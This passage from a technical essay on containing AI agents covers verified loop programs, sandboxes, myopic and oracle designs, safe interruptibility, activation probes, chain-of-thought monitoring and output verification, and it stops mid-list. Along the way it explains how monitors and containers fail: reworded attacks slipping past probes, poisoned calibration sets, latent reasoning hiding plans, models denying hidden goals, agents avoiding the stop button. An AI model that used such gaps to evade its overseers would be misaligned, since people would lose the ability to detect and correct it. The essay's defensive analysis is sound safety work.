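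Such a container suits hypersafety policies, which generalise Schneider's safety properties from one run to several. Any violation of a hypersafety policy can be demonstrated with a finite set of finite runs. Demonstrating a violation of noninterference takes two runs. If the policy is that a program must never reveal all k parts of a divided secret, even to someone who combines many runs, it may take k. The main result, given in a thesis by Ngo, is that for programs that always finish processing each input, a black-box container can enforce any testable hypersafety policy that at least one program satisfies.

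"Testable" means a program can decide whether the runs observed so far already make a violation certain. The halting problem makes some policies untestable. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a policy that requires every output to be a further step in a calculation that never ends. Once a program outputs a step from a calculation that will end, it is bound to break the policy later, but no general method can recognise when this has happened.

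These theorems assume deterministic programs, which a language model resembles only with a fixed seed and a limit on reply length. The extra copies also need somewhere to run. The company would have to simulate the database for a second copy of the billing agent, so that it doesn't make a second set of changes to the real one.

*Gray-box runtime enforcement of hyperproperties* (Hsu, Oliveira da Costa and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider class of policies, including some that require another run of a certain kind to exist. For example, a login page may send its data only to an address that it could also have used with no advertisement loaded. No finite set of runs can show that this policy is violated, because the required run might still occur later. The paper shows that an enforcer with no knowledge of the system may have to alter correct behaviour to be safe, and that partial knowledge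 can remove this need. With such knowledge, the paper's enforcers slowed programs by 3.5–28%. The enforcer becomes more precise by relying on an accurate description of the program, which makes the method dependent on the system's structure.

### Containment verification

Before anything runs, Moon and Varshney prove that the agent's loop program obeys a simpler kind of rule than noninterference. A procedure with no body represents the AI and may return any value of a fixed type, or set of permitted values, called Action. Action might contain "read the file at this path" and "call this tool with these arguments", and nothing outside the set can reach the checked part of the loop program.

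Each action leads to a boundary event, which represents either an effect on the outside world or, if the loop program refuses the action, no effect. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the state before the step, the action, the event and the state after it. Moon and Varshney then describe the loop program twice, in a short abstract model of what it should do and in a detailed model of how it does it. Their theorem has two assumptions:

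1. In the abstract model, every step satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI produces.
2. The detailed model refines the abstract one. The two start in matching states, and for each step of the detailed model the abstract model has a step with the same action, a matching event and a matching state afterwards. If the abstract step satisfies the policy, so does the detailed one.

Therefore, whichever AI is used, every step of the detailed model satisfies the policy. The proof goes through a run one step at a time and builds the matching abstract run from the same actions. The first assumption covers every sequence of actions, including the one in this run. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verifies both assumptions for a given loop program.

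The theorem applies to a deployed agent only if every effect on the outside world goes through the interface (effect exclusivity) and corresponds to an event in the model. Dafny does not prove either condition. The trusted base (the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold) also includes the policy, the rules that match one model to the other, Dafny and its compiler, and the code that turns the AI's raw text into a typed action. It does not include the AI, its training or its prompts.

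#### A file-reading agent, step by step

Suppose the company wants an agent only to find out why last night's billing run failed. The agent may read files in the billing log folder, call one tool that looks up error codes, and take at most 50 steps. Moon and Varshney verified a policy for PocketFlow with the same three parts: reads stay under a chosen folder, tool calls stay on an allowlist, and the number of steps has a limit.

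The model first requests last night's log. The path is in the permitted folder, so the loop program reads the file and records the read. The model then requests the payroll file, but the loop program rejects the request and the record of reads stays unchanged. The loop program also rejects a request for a mail tool. After 50 steps, it stops accepting actions.

No cleverer sequence would succeed, because the record of reads, tool calls and steps satisfies all three conditions after every step. The record starts empty, so it satisfies them at the start. If it satisfies them before an action, it also satisfies them afterwards, because the loop program adds an entry that meets the conditions when the action is permitted and adds no forbidden entry when it is not. With 10,000 possible actions at each of 50 steps, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the proof covers them all by dealing with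 each kind of action once.

The condition for files requires only that each recorded path start with the name of the permitted folder. A path that meets this condition can still lead outside the folder through a shortcut, so the policy or the sandbox below has to deal with shortcuts.

#### The PocketFlow trial

PocketFlow is a framework of about 100 lines, and the interface that Moon and Varshney verified has four kinds of action. AI models did most of the work on the specifications and proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and repaired the formal text. Dafny checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust the models' reasoning. But a valid proof is useless if the specification is badly chosen, so Moon and Varshney added safeguards against bad specifications.

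The main safeguard is that the step that writes the safety condition receives no information about the implementation, so it cannot restate what the code already does. Each specification must also be well formed, and it must fail when someone strips the proof of its content or plants a plausible error in it.

Moon and Varshney ran the process on two small agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions, each with and without the barrier. All four runs passed every test, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Checking took 1.2–2.5 seconds for each path through an agent. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, and the runs without the barrier used 25–56% more than those with it. When they fed the compiled program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

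The document agent was supposed to retrieve only documents on an approved list, but the specification template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. With the barrier in place, the model recorded document retrievals in the tool-call field, so the proof did show that every retrieved document was on the list. Without the barrier, the model left that field empty. The condition "every recorded tool call is on the list" is true of an empty record, whatever documents the agent retrieves. Dafny accepted the proof and all three tests passed, although nothing checked the documents. Moon and Varshney propose a further test that each condition applies to at least one possible event.

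Two small agents and a four-action interface are enough to show that the method can work, but not that it scales to frameworks with dozens of actions and more complicated control flow, which Moon and Varshney leave to future work. The document agent is arguably the more useful result, because its flaw was an ordinary mistake that a reader of the final proof could easily have missed.

### The same agent with a general shell

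A shell is a program that runs typed commands. Developers like to give agents a shell because it replaces dozens of special tools, and an agent that repairs software can hardly work without one. Suppose the company adds a shell to the log-reading agent's allowlist and changes nothing else.

| Condition | With the narrow interface | With the shell |
|---|---|---|
| Reads stay in the log folder | Holds for reads through the interface | The shell can read any file that the agent's account can read |
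| Only listed tools run | Only the error-code lookup can run | Still true, but the shell can start other programs |
| At most 50 steps | At most 50 small actions | At most 50 commands, each of which can start any number of actions |

Dafny would still accept the proof, but the proof would cover much less, because the events in the model would no longer represent everything the agent does to the outside world. Moon and Varshney say the guarantee would then cover only the shell.

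A policy that inspects each command and refuses the harmful ones cannot restore the guarantee, because the shell's command language is a full programming language. Deciding whether an arbitrary command will do harm is therefore the problem that Alfonseca and colleagues proved undecidable. An allowlist of exact commands avoids the problem, but it is a narrow interface again. Without one, the company has to rely on a sandbox around the shell and on the kernel that enforces it.

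### How far the seL4 proofs reach

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that the C code of the seL4 kernel behaves only as an abstract specification allows, whatever programs run on top of it. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and keeps only the most basic functions of an operating system. A further proof in 2013 established a form of noninterference between programs that the kernel keeps apart, though it did not cover leaks through timing.

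The guarantees from seL4 and containment verification hold for any AI architecture because the proofs concern only the container, not the system inside it. The seL4 kernel controls access to memory and communication between programs, but it does not represent things like invoices or approved documents. Moon and Varshney's policy can refer to such things, but their proof assumes that the underlying Python software, operating system and hardware work correctly. They compare their exclusions with those of the seL4 proof, which left out hardware faults. Their theorem is about a model of the loop program, while Klein and colleagues proved theirs about the kernel's C code.

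In principle, a kernel like seL4 could block every route from an agent to the outside except the checked loop program, so a proof would cover much of effect exclusivity. But most agents today run on Linux, whose kernel has tens of millions of lines of code and no comparable proof. Accelerators are another obstacle because they read and write memory directly, which the original seL4 proof assumed no device did.

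### Harm through permitted actions

A policy on actions can limit who receives the agent's reports and how often, but it cannot ensure that the reports are truthful or free of manipulation. The company could add a second AI model to judge them, but the guarantee would then depend on assumptions about that model's behavior, which containment verification was meant to avoid.

Permitted actions can also do damage directly. If the agent may correct invoices, the container can check each correction against any rules the company can write down, such as requiring that an invoice's total equal the sum of its lines. Because the policy can refer to the state, it can also limit the combined value of all corrections in one night to £10,000, which caps the loss even if every correction is wrong. The container cannot detect an invoice for hours that nobody worked unless there is a trusted record of the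 hours to compare it with.

An agent can also do harm by failing to act. If it never repairs the billing run, it has taken no forbidden step. The limit in Schneider's example of paying customers applies here too, because a container can stop the agent but cannot make it do the job. The company can set a deadline after which a person takes over. Until then, it cannot tell from the record of events whether the agent is stuck on a hard fault or has deliberately stopped trying.

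## Measures that depend on how the system works inside

A developer needs a measure that relies on an agent's internals to tell whether the agent is stuck or has deliberately stopped trying. Some measures of this kind shape the objective or the learning rule so that the system has no reason to work against its container. Others read its activations or written reasoning, remove part of its network, or compare its output with that of a second run. Changing the system can make the assumption behind any of these measures false, even if the container stays the same.

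### A reward that ends when the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a sealed room with an objective designed for it. The agent runs on a computer in the room, disconnected from the outside world. A human operator sits beside it, reads the text it displays, and types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent works in episodes of limited length and chooses its actions to maximise its reward for the current episode only. The operator can press a button to leave, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0.

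The agent then has no reason to seek power outside the room:

1. It chooses actions only for the reward they bring in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves.
3. By then, every reward for the episode is fixed.
4. No change in the outside world can therefore raise the reward it is maximising.

If the sealed room were the only safeguard, the agent could still affect the outside world by persuading the operator to do something after leaving. With this objective, the agent gains nothing by trying.

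The argument assumes that the agent knows how its rewards work, but the agent has to learn this. It considers many models of the world, updates their probabilities from experience and plans with the most probable one. In one model, the reward is the number the operator types. In another, it is whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell, which somebody could alter after the episode. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit the evidence equally well, but only the second gives the agent a reason to influence events outside.

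Cohen and colleagues make the second kind of model less probable by penalising memory. A model's initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it needs to calculate what happens during an episode, and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.01, a model that needs three more cells than its rival starts with a millionth of the weight. Their safety proof makes two main assumptions:

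- **Prior support.** The true environment is among the models the agent considers.
- **Space requirements.** Any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent's actions affect its reward through the outside world needs more memory than the true model does.

Under these assumptions, as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1.

The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes must pass before the agent is safe. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. The first assumption makes the agent impossible to build, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. To support the second assumption, they found that among programs with above-median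 scores on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea but is little evidence about the particular models in the proof. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), reaches the same conclusions and still describes the agent as impractical.

Even if the proof applies, the agent still does best by giving answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. It could also threaten to cause harm outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could carry out such a threat only through the operator, who could do nothing after leaving.

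The premise fails if the agent's objective extends beyond one episode. In the proof this cannot happen, because the algorithm explicitly maximises the reward for one episode. A language model trained with rewards for single episodes might still have an objective that extends further, because nobody writes an objective into it.

### Oracles whose reward depends on nobody reading the answer

An oracle's answers are meant for use in the outside world, so its makers cannot rely on sealing it off. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed that an arbitrarily intelligent oracle would get the highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release. Their counterfactual oracle has no incentive to give such an answer, because it earns a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote.

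Suppose the company asks for the price of a share in three months' time. The oracle gives a number, o. With some small probability, an erasure event E then occurs: the answer stays hidden from everyone, and an automatic system waits three months, records the true price F and scores the answer. If no erasure occurs, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and people read the answer afterwards. The reward is

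R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the highest expected score by giving the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)². The oracle therefore does best by giving the price it expects if nobody reads its answer. A manipulative answer would need a reader, and the oracle earns nothing when it has one.

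This makes the oracle inaccurate whenever its answer affects the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction became public, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. So if a company would have made 6 and the public prediction was 6, it made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody saw, but not for those that people read.

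Training with erasures is also slow and laborious. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if they occur once in 100 questions, the other 99 provide no feedback. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment after each erasure without having seen the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

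Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks its answer from a short list its makers believe is safe. The list limits the output of any system, but the design also requires the oracle to maximise its reward for the current answer alone. An oracle that aimed for a high total reward over many questions could spread a dangerous message across several answers, each harmless by itself. Two oracles could do the same. If answers of up to 5 bits are safe and a question has 1,024 possible answers, the company might ask each of two oracles for half of the 10 bits it needs. This is safe only if the company can check and reward the first half before it asks for the second.

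Both designs rely on the oracle maximising the reward its makers defined. If training has produced a system with some other aim, the only remaining protection is that the low-bandwidth oracle is restricted to its list.

### Learning from being stopped

A container can include a stop button that works on any system, but a system that keeps learning may learn to avoid situations in which people press it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in. Outdoor work therefore earns a reward of about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted it to fetch boxes whenever it could.

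Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods of reinforcement learning, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the long-run reward for taking action a in state s. After each step, both adjust the estimate towards the reward just received plus a discounted value for the next state, s′. They differ in how they calculate that value:

- Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, max Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′.
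- Sarsa uses Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next.

During an interruption, the operator chooses the next action. Sarsa includes this forced action in its estimates, so it assigns lower values to states in which the operator interrupts the agent. Q-learning values each state as if the agent were free to act.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that unmodified Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, an agent can get a reward of 1 per step on a route where it is interrupted at least half the time, or 0.9 per step on a route where it is never interrupted. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so without interruptions the first route is worth 2 and the second 1.8. Interruptions reduce the first to less than 1.75, and Sarsa learns to prefer the second. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to how it updates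 its table, using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

These results hold in the limit, for environments with finitely many states that the agent can keep revisiting. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, so at first the interruption mechanism must sometimes let it continue, although the probability of obeying the button can rise towards 1. Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment. They did not know whether every method that adjusts behaviour directly, without a table of values, could easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradient, one such method, among those that need modification to be safely interruptible.

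This limits how far the theorem applies to language models, because developers commonly use policy-gradient methods when they train these models with reinforcement learning. A model with fixed weights does not learn from interruptions in this way while it is in use. But if the billing agent keeps notes on when employees stopped it, those notes could affect its later behaviour.

### Probes as tripwires

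A developer who already has a trained model can try to read its activations instead of changing its objective. A probe is a small classifier that turns activations into a score, and a tripwire can halt the system when the score passes a threshold. This is a semantic tripwire, so it works only if the activations represent what the developer wants to detect.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to recognise requests for help with cyber-attacks. The researchers worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The probes are meant to detect harmful user requests rather than harmful intentions in the model, but the paper gives detailed error rates for probes close to practical use.

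For each token in a prompt, the model produces a list of activations, x, at a layer near the middle of the network. The simplest probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, w, and averages the results over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) × Σ w·xⱼ

In a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code, one harmful request barely changes this average. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that instead calculates a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest one. They trained it only on shorter prompts because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. They also compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify each request.

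| Test | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks reworded by an automated adversary missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

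The selected probe uses less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as the language model, because it reads activations that have already been computed. Kramár and colleagues sent the prompts on which the probe was uncertain, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem for a tripwire. Suppose a service receives a million ordinary prompts and 100 short attacks a day. At the selected probe's rates, it would catch 91 of the attacks and flag 7,000 harmless prompts, so only about one alarm in 78 would be real. Halting the system at every alarm would make it unusable. The operator could send flagged prompts for a second check, but then its protection would depend on that check too.

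Probes can also add variety to a set of defences. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combined a probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations with a small separate classifier. The pair did better than a group of separate classifiers that used more compute, because a probe and a separate classifier are less likely to make the same mistakes. Babcock and colleagues similarly advise combining different kinds of containment.

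#### Looking for deception

For containment, the more important use of probes would be to detect a model that is hiding what it intends to do. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested this on models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. The probe scored each denial after a follow-up question, "Did you respond truthfully?" In conversations with users on an enterprise tier, it caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers.

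In conversations with free-tier users, the probe caught only 2%, no better than flagging answers at random. The paper argues that the probe was still working correctly, because the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal in that setting. When the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour, the probe could again distinguish the denials. If this explanation is right, the probe detects a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it outputs, which is not enough for a developer to tell whether the model will act on a hidden goal.

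*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) makes the related objection that earlier successes at detecting deception all relied on the model lying, so that its representation of the truth conflicted with its output. A model that represented a harmful action as right could describe it sincerely, leaving no conflict for the probe to find.

#### Thresholds, long tasks and new versions

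Researchers often summarise a probe's accuracy by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A tripwire also needs a threshold, and a good AUROC does not guarantee a good one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that combined activations with observable features. One had an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64% of positive cases at a threshold intended to give 5% false alarms.

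Agents make this harder because each step of a task is another chance for a false alarm. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and the errors are independent, it will halt about 40% of harmless 50-step tasks. In one of Gao's tests with agents, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of 38 positive cases at the 5% setting. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases before the test, so treats this result as insufficiently supported. In the same test, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19–20%.

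The threshold can also stop working when the developer updates the model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model without changing the probes or thresholds. They ran 18 tests on 16 public model updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. The two groups differed in both the kind of update and the format of the prompts, so the comparison does not show which kind of update is riskier.

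In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. If scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would produce the worst-case increase.

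Shire and Kim restored the intended false-alarm rate without newly labelled data by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the probe's threshold. The stored set then becomes part of the trusted base. When an adversary had replaced 1% of it with harmful prompts, the reset probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Someone who controlled the update could also reduce detection of one category of harm without setting off either of the two checks that needed no new labels. But this worked for only one of the three categories tested, and in three of five trials.

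### Written reasoning

Unlike a probe, which gives a number, a model's written reasoning may contain a plan that a person or another program can read before the loop program carries it out. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or request a tool. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere describe monitoring this text as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety.

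A language model's reasoning can be monitored because it passes through text. A typical model can do only a limited number of consecutive calculation steps for each token. If a task needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that when a task is hard enough, the written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the calculation. On easy tasks it may not be necessary, so there is less reason to trust the text, and a harmful action that takes little thought may leave no trace in it.

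A different model architecture could remove the text altogether. In latent reasoning, a model feeds its activations back into itself instead of turning each step into words. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while 4,000 activations stored at 16 bits each can hold 64,000. A model that can pass on that much at each step depends less on written steps. The company's sandbox and allowlist would work as before, but the reasoning monitor could read only the final requests.

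Changes in training can make a model's chain of thought harder to monitor, even if the architecture stays the same. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* mentions new reinforcement-learning rewards as one possible cause. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Developers therefore have to measure monitorability again for each model. The same paper proposes two inexpensive measures, legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text includes the steps needed to reach the answer). A capable language model can score both. Text that scores well on both could still differ from the calculation that produced the action.

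*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what a developer would need to show before relying on this kind of monitoring. One requirement is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe with reasoning it does not write down, including what it can work out in a single pass through the network. Another is that advanced models keep producing readable reasoning. If they do not, developers might train a second model to translate the models' internal reasoning into text, but would then have to show that the translation is accurate.

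### Capabilities in a removable part

Removing a dangerous capability from the model would leave less for a monitor to detect. In ordinary training, every example can change weights throughout the network, so the developer cannot simply find the weights responsible for one capability and delete them. *Gradient Routing* (2024) changes training so that certain material affects only a chosen region of the network.

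For each example, training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would improve the model's output. Gradient routing multiplies parts of this gradient by numbers called masks, which depend on the data. A mask of 1 lets the update through and a mask of 0 blocks it, so routed examples update only a chosen region of the network. The masks do not change the activations, so the whole network still helps process every example.

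A developer can label documents about breaking into computers, route them to one block of the network, and then delete that block from the model that repairs customers' billing systems while keeping it in the version for the company's own security staff. A container can refuse a harmful request only after the model has made it, but a model without the capability could not work out how to make the request. The developer could also train on useful but dangerous material without leaving that knowledge in every copy of the model.

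Deleting the block removes the capability only if the capability depends on that block. If the labels miss 1% of a million relevant documents, 10,000 of them will train the rest of the network. The rest may also learn enough from harmless material, such as manuals on network administration, to reconstruct what the developer removed. Further training without the masks could restore the capability, so a test on the original model would no longer apply to the updated one. Even a test on the updated model is reliable only if the model performs as well as it can.

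### Checking outputs against a second run

Re-running a model can reveal whether someone has altered its output, and does not require interpreting its activations. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses this method to detect stolen weights hidden in a model's ordinary-looking replies. A bandwidth cap slows such theft, and verification reduces how much of the permitted traffic can carry stolen data. Neither this method nor the prototype Anthropic built for the same purpose can catch a message that the model composes itself.

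A language model chooses tokens using random numbers, which the computer generates from a starting value called a seed. A second computer with the same weights, input and seed can therefore repeat the choices and compare the results. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues wanted containers to provide this reproducibility. If an intruder on the first computer has changed tokens to encode data, the two computers' results will differ.

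Even runs without tampering can differ slightly, because computers round numbers and the result may depend on the chip or the order of the calculations. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model picks. The verifier has to accept such differences, so an intruder can encode data in the choice between accepted tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a free choice carries up to 16.6 bits. If the verifier accepts two tokens at one position in 100 and only one everywhere else, the maximum falls to an average of 0.01 bits per token, and the theft takes over 1,600 times as long.

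The company can re-run only a random 1% of replies. If each altered reply would fail the check, an intruder who alters 500 replies has less than a 1% chance of escaping notice. But a company that keeps testing its traffic will eventually get false alarms. With 100 independent tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is 63%. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) is about detection that avoids this problem. A test is anytime-valid if its overall false-alarm rate stays below the chosen limit however often someone looks at the results and whenever they decide to stop.

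Verification works for any model that the company can run again under the same conditions, so it requires fewer assumptions about the model than a probe does. But the verifier needs the seed, a complete record of the inputs, and a copy of the weights, and the company then has a second copy of the weights to protect. If a model updated its weights while working, the company could not rerun it under the same conditions unless it had saved every intermediate version.

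### How often the premises need checking

Measures that depend on a system's internals can reveal things that a boundary cannot, such as a plan in the written reasoning before any request reaches a tool. However, each measure relies on an assumption about how the system works, and developers have to check it again whenever they change the relevant part of the system. Rechecking a probe's threshold may take only a set of stored prompts. No comparable test exists for whether a language model maximises its reward for the current episode and nothing else. If a company uses these measures inside a sandbox with tight permissions, a false assumption removes one layer of protection, but any permission the company granted because it trusted that layer becomes unsafe.

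| Measure | Structural premise | Mechanism | What it adds to an agnostic container | Change that would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed myopic agent | The agent maximises reward for one episode and models its world correctly | The reward ends before the door opens | No incentive to use the operator to affect the outside world | An objective that spans several episodes |
| Counterfactual oracle | The oracle maximises only the reward its makers defined | It earns a reward only for unread answers | No incentive to manipulate readers | Any reward that depends on how people react |
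| Low-bandwidth oracle | The oracle maximises reward for one answer at a time | It chooses from a short list, and people check each answer before the next | No incentive to spread a message over several answers | A reward for a whole series of answers |
| Safe interruptibility | The learning rule ignores forced actions | Q-learning or modified Sarsa | No learned tendency to avoid the stop button | Training with unmodified Sarsa or policy gradient |
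| Activation probe | Activations represent the target in a known way | A classifier halts the system above a threshold | Detection of harmful requests or deception before any action | New weights, or a model that is not lying |
| Reasoning monitor | The reasoning behind an action passes through readable text | A person or program reads it before the action | Warning of a plan | Latent reasoning, or training that makes the text less informative |
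| Removable capability | The capability depends on one region of the network | Masked training, then deletion of the region | The model cannot plan certain actions | Further training without masks |
| Output verification | Weights, inputs and seed determine the output almost exactly | A second run repeats the choices | Detection of stolen data hidden in replies | Unrecorded inputs or seeds, or weights that change during use |

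## Systems built from several components

Containment also depends on how a developer joins an agent's parts. The billing agent's parts include the model, the loop program, the tools, the memory where it keeps notes, the outside services it calls and any other agents it works with. Before the company can contain the agent, it has to decide which of these parts go inside the container.

### Where to draw the boundary

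A company could sandbox the whole system, each component separately, or only the code that the model writes.

| Boundary | What it limits | What the company still has to trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box around everything | Every effect on the host and the network | Whatever the box has to contact outside | Parts inside can interfere with one another, and a fault in the box stops the whole agent |
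| One box per component | What each component can reach | The program that passes data between the boxes | Somebody has to check every link |
| Code execution only | The code that the model writes | The loop program and every tool outside the box | Tools act with whatever rights they have on the host |

A sandbox meant to enclose the whole system usually leaves out some component. A large model, for example, runs on its developer's servers, so a sandbox on the user's computer must allow a network connection to the model.

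Developers can buy or download software for all three arrangements. Anthropic has published a sandbox program that can enclose a single process, a whole agent or a tool server. The company's Claude Code documentation describes some arrangements that run on the user's own operating system and others that put Claude Code itself inside a container or virtual machine.

Anthropic changed where it drew the boundary in Cowork, whose loop program at first ran inside the virtual machine. Claude Code, by contrast, has a privileged process outside its sandbox that decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command. A persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command without protection. Anthropic points out that the first version of Cowork had no such process, so no component could grant an exception.

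When Cowork's loop program ran inside the virtual machine, Cowork stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop program out so that Claude could still answer the user and help find the fault. It made the same change in another agent system, where the loop program now calls the container like any other tool. If the container fails, the model receives an error message and can request a new container.

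Anthropic also moved Cowork's local tool servers out of the virtual machine. These servers connect the model to other software through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. They were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to the machine could break them. Some had to run on the host anyway because they worked with programs there, such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow.

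Anthropic judges that moving the loop program out of the virtual machine had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls the files and network that the agent's code can reach. It gives no measurements, but the argument is sound for that code. The move also prevents code in the virtual machine from tampering with the loop program. But a flaw in the loop program now exposes the host, and the argument doesn't cover the tool servers.

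Lampson's rule lets a confined program call only programs that the customer has confined or trusts. When Anthropic moved the tool servers, they went from the confined group to the trusted group. Lampson also considered total isolation, a stricter rule under which a confined program can't call any other program. This would be sufficient, but he called it impractical because it forbids even requests to the operating system.

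Every useful container therefore depends on a list of trusted programs, and remote services are the hardest to justify including. Anthropic notes that a user can read a local tool's code and keep it at a fixed version, whereas a remote tool can change after the user has approved it. Users often can't find out what is on the list. Willison (2026), a software blogger, complains that sandboxing products rarely have thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

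### Safe parts can make an unsafe whole

A joined system may leak even if the company has checked every component separately and found that none of them leaks. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed this for noninterference, the property that secret inputs make no difference to public outputs.

In a small example using the status page, the secret is again whether a customer is insolvent. A file program reads the customer's record and sends "yes" or "no" to a posting program, which tosses a coin. On heads, the posting program posts "Done" for yes and "Finished" for no. On tails, it swaps the two words. Each word appears half the time whatever the answer, so the page reveals nothing about the customer. The file program doesn't leak the secret either, because it posts nothing in public.

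If the posting program sends the result of the coin flip to the file program before receiving the answer, the file program can reverse its answer whenever the coin lands tails. The page then shows "Done" for every insolvent customer and "Finished" for every solvent one.

The check on the posting program assumed that nobody chose the answer after seeing the coin, but that assumption fails when information flows both ways. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives when components are joined without feedback, and gave a method of joining components with feedback that preserves it. In the example, stopping the posting program from reporting the coin toss is enough to preserve noninterference. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean found that a family of related properties generally survives when systems run side by side or when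 one passes its output to the next, but many of these properties can fail when the second system also sends something back.

This is bad news for agents, which run on feedback between the model and its tools.

A developer can instead require each component to meet a stricter condition. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a property called restrictiveness. If every component has it, the combined system has it too. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) proves the same for the perfect security property, the weakest condition under which no information passes from secret to public. The posting program fails this condition on its own, because once the coin has landed, changing the answer changes the word. Both results cover only which outputs are possible, not how probable they are, so information could still leak through the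 probabilities. The company would also have to show that every component has the property, including those that contain a language model.

### Three harmless permissions

Permissions can also fail to add up in a much simpler way. Suppose the company builds three components, each with its own model:

- The file reader can read customers' contracts but cannot contact anyone.
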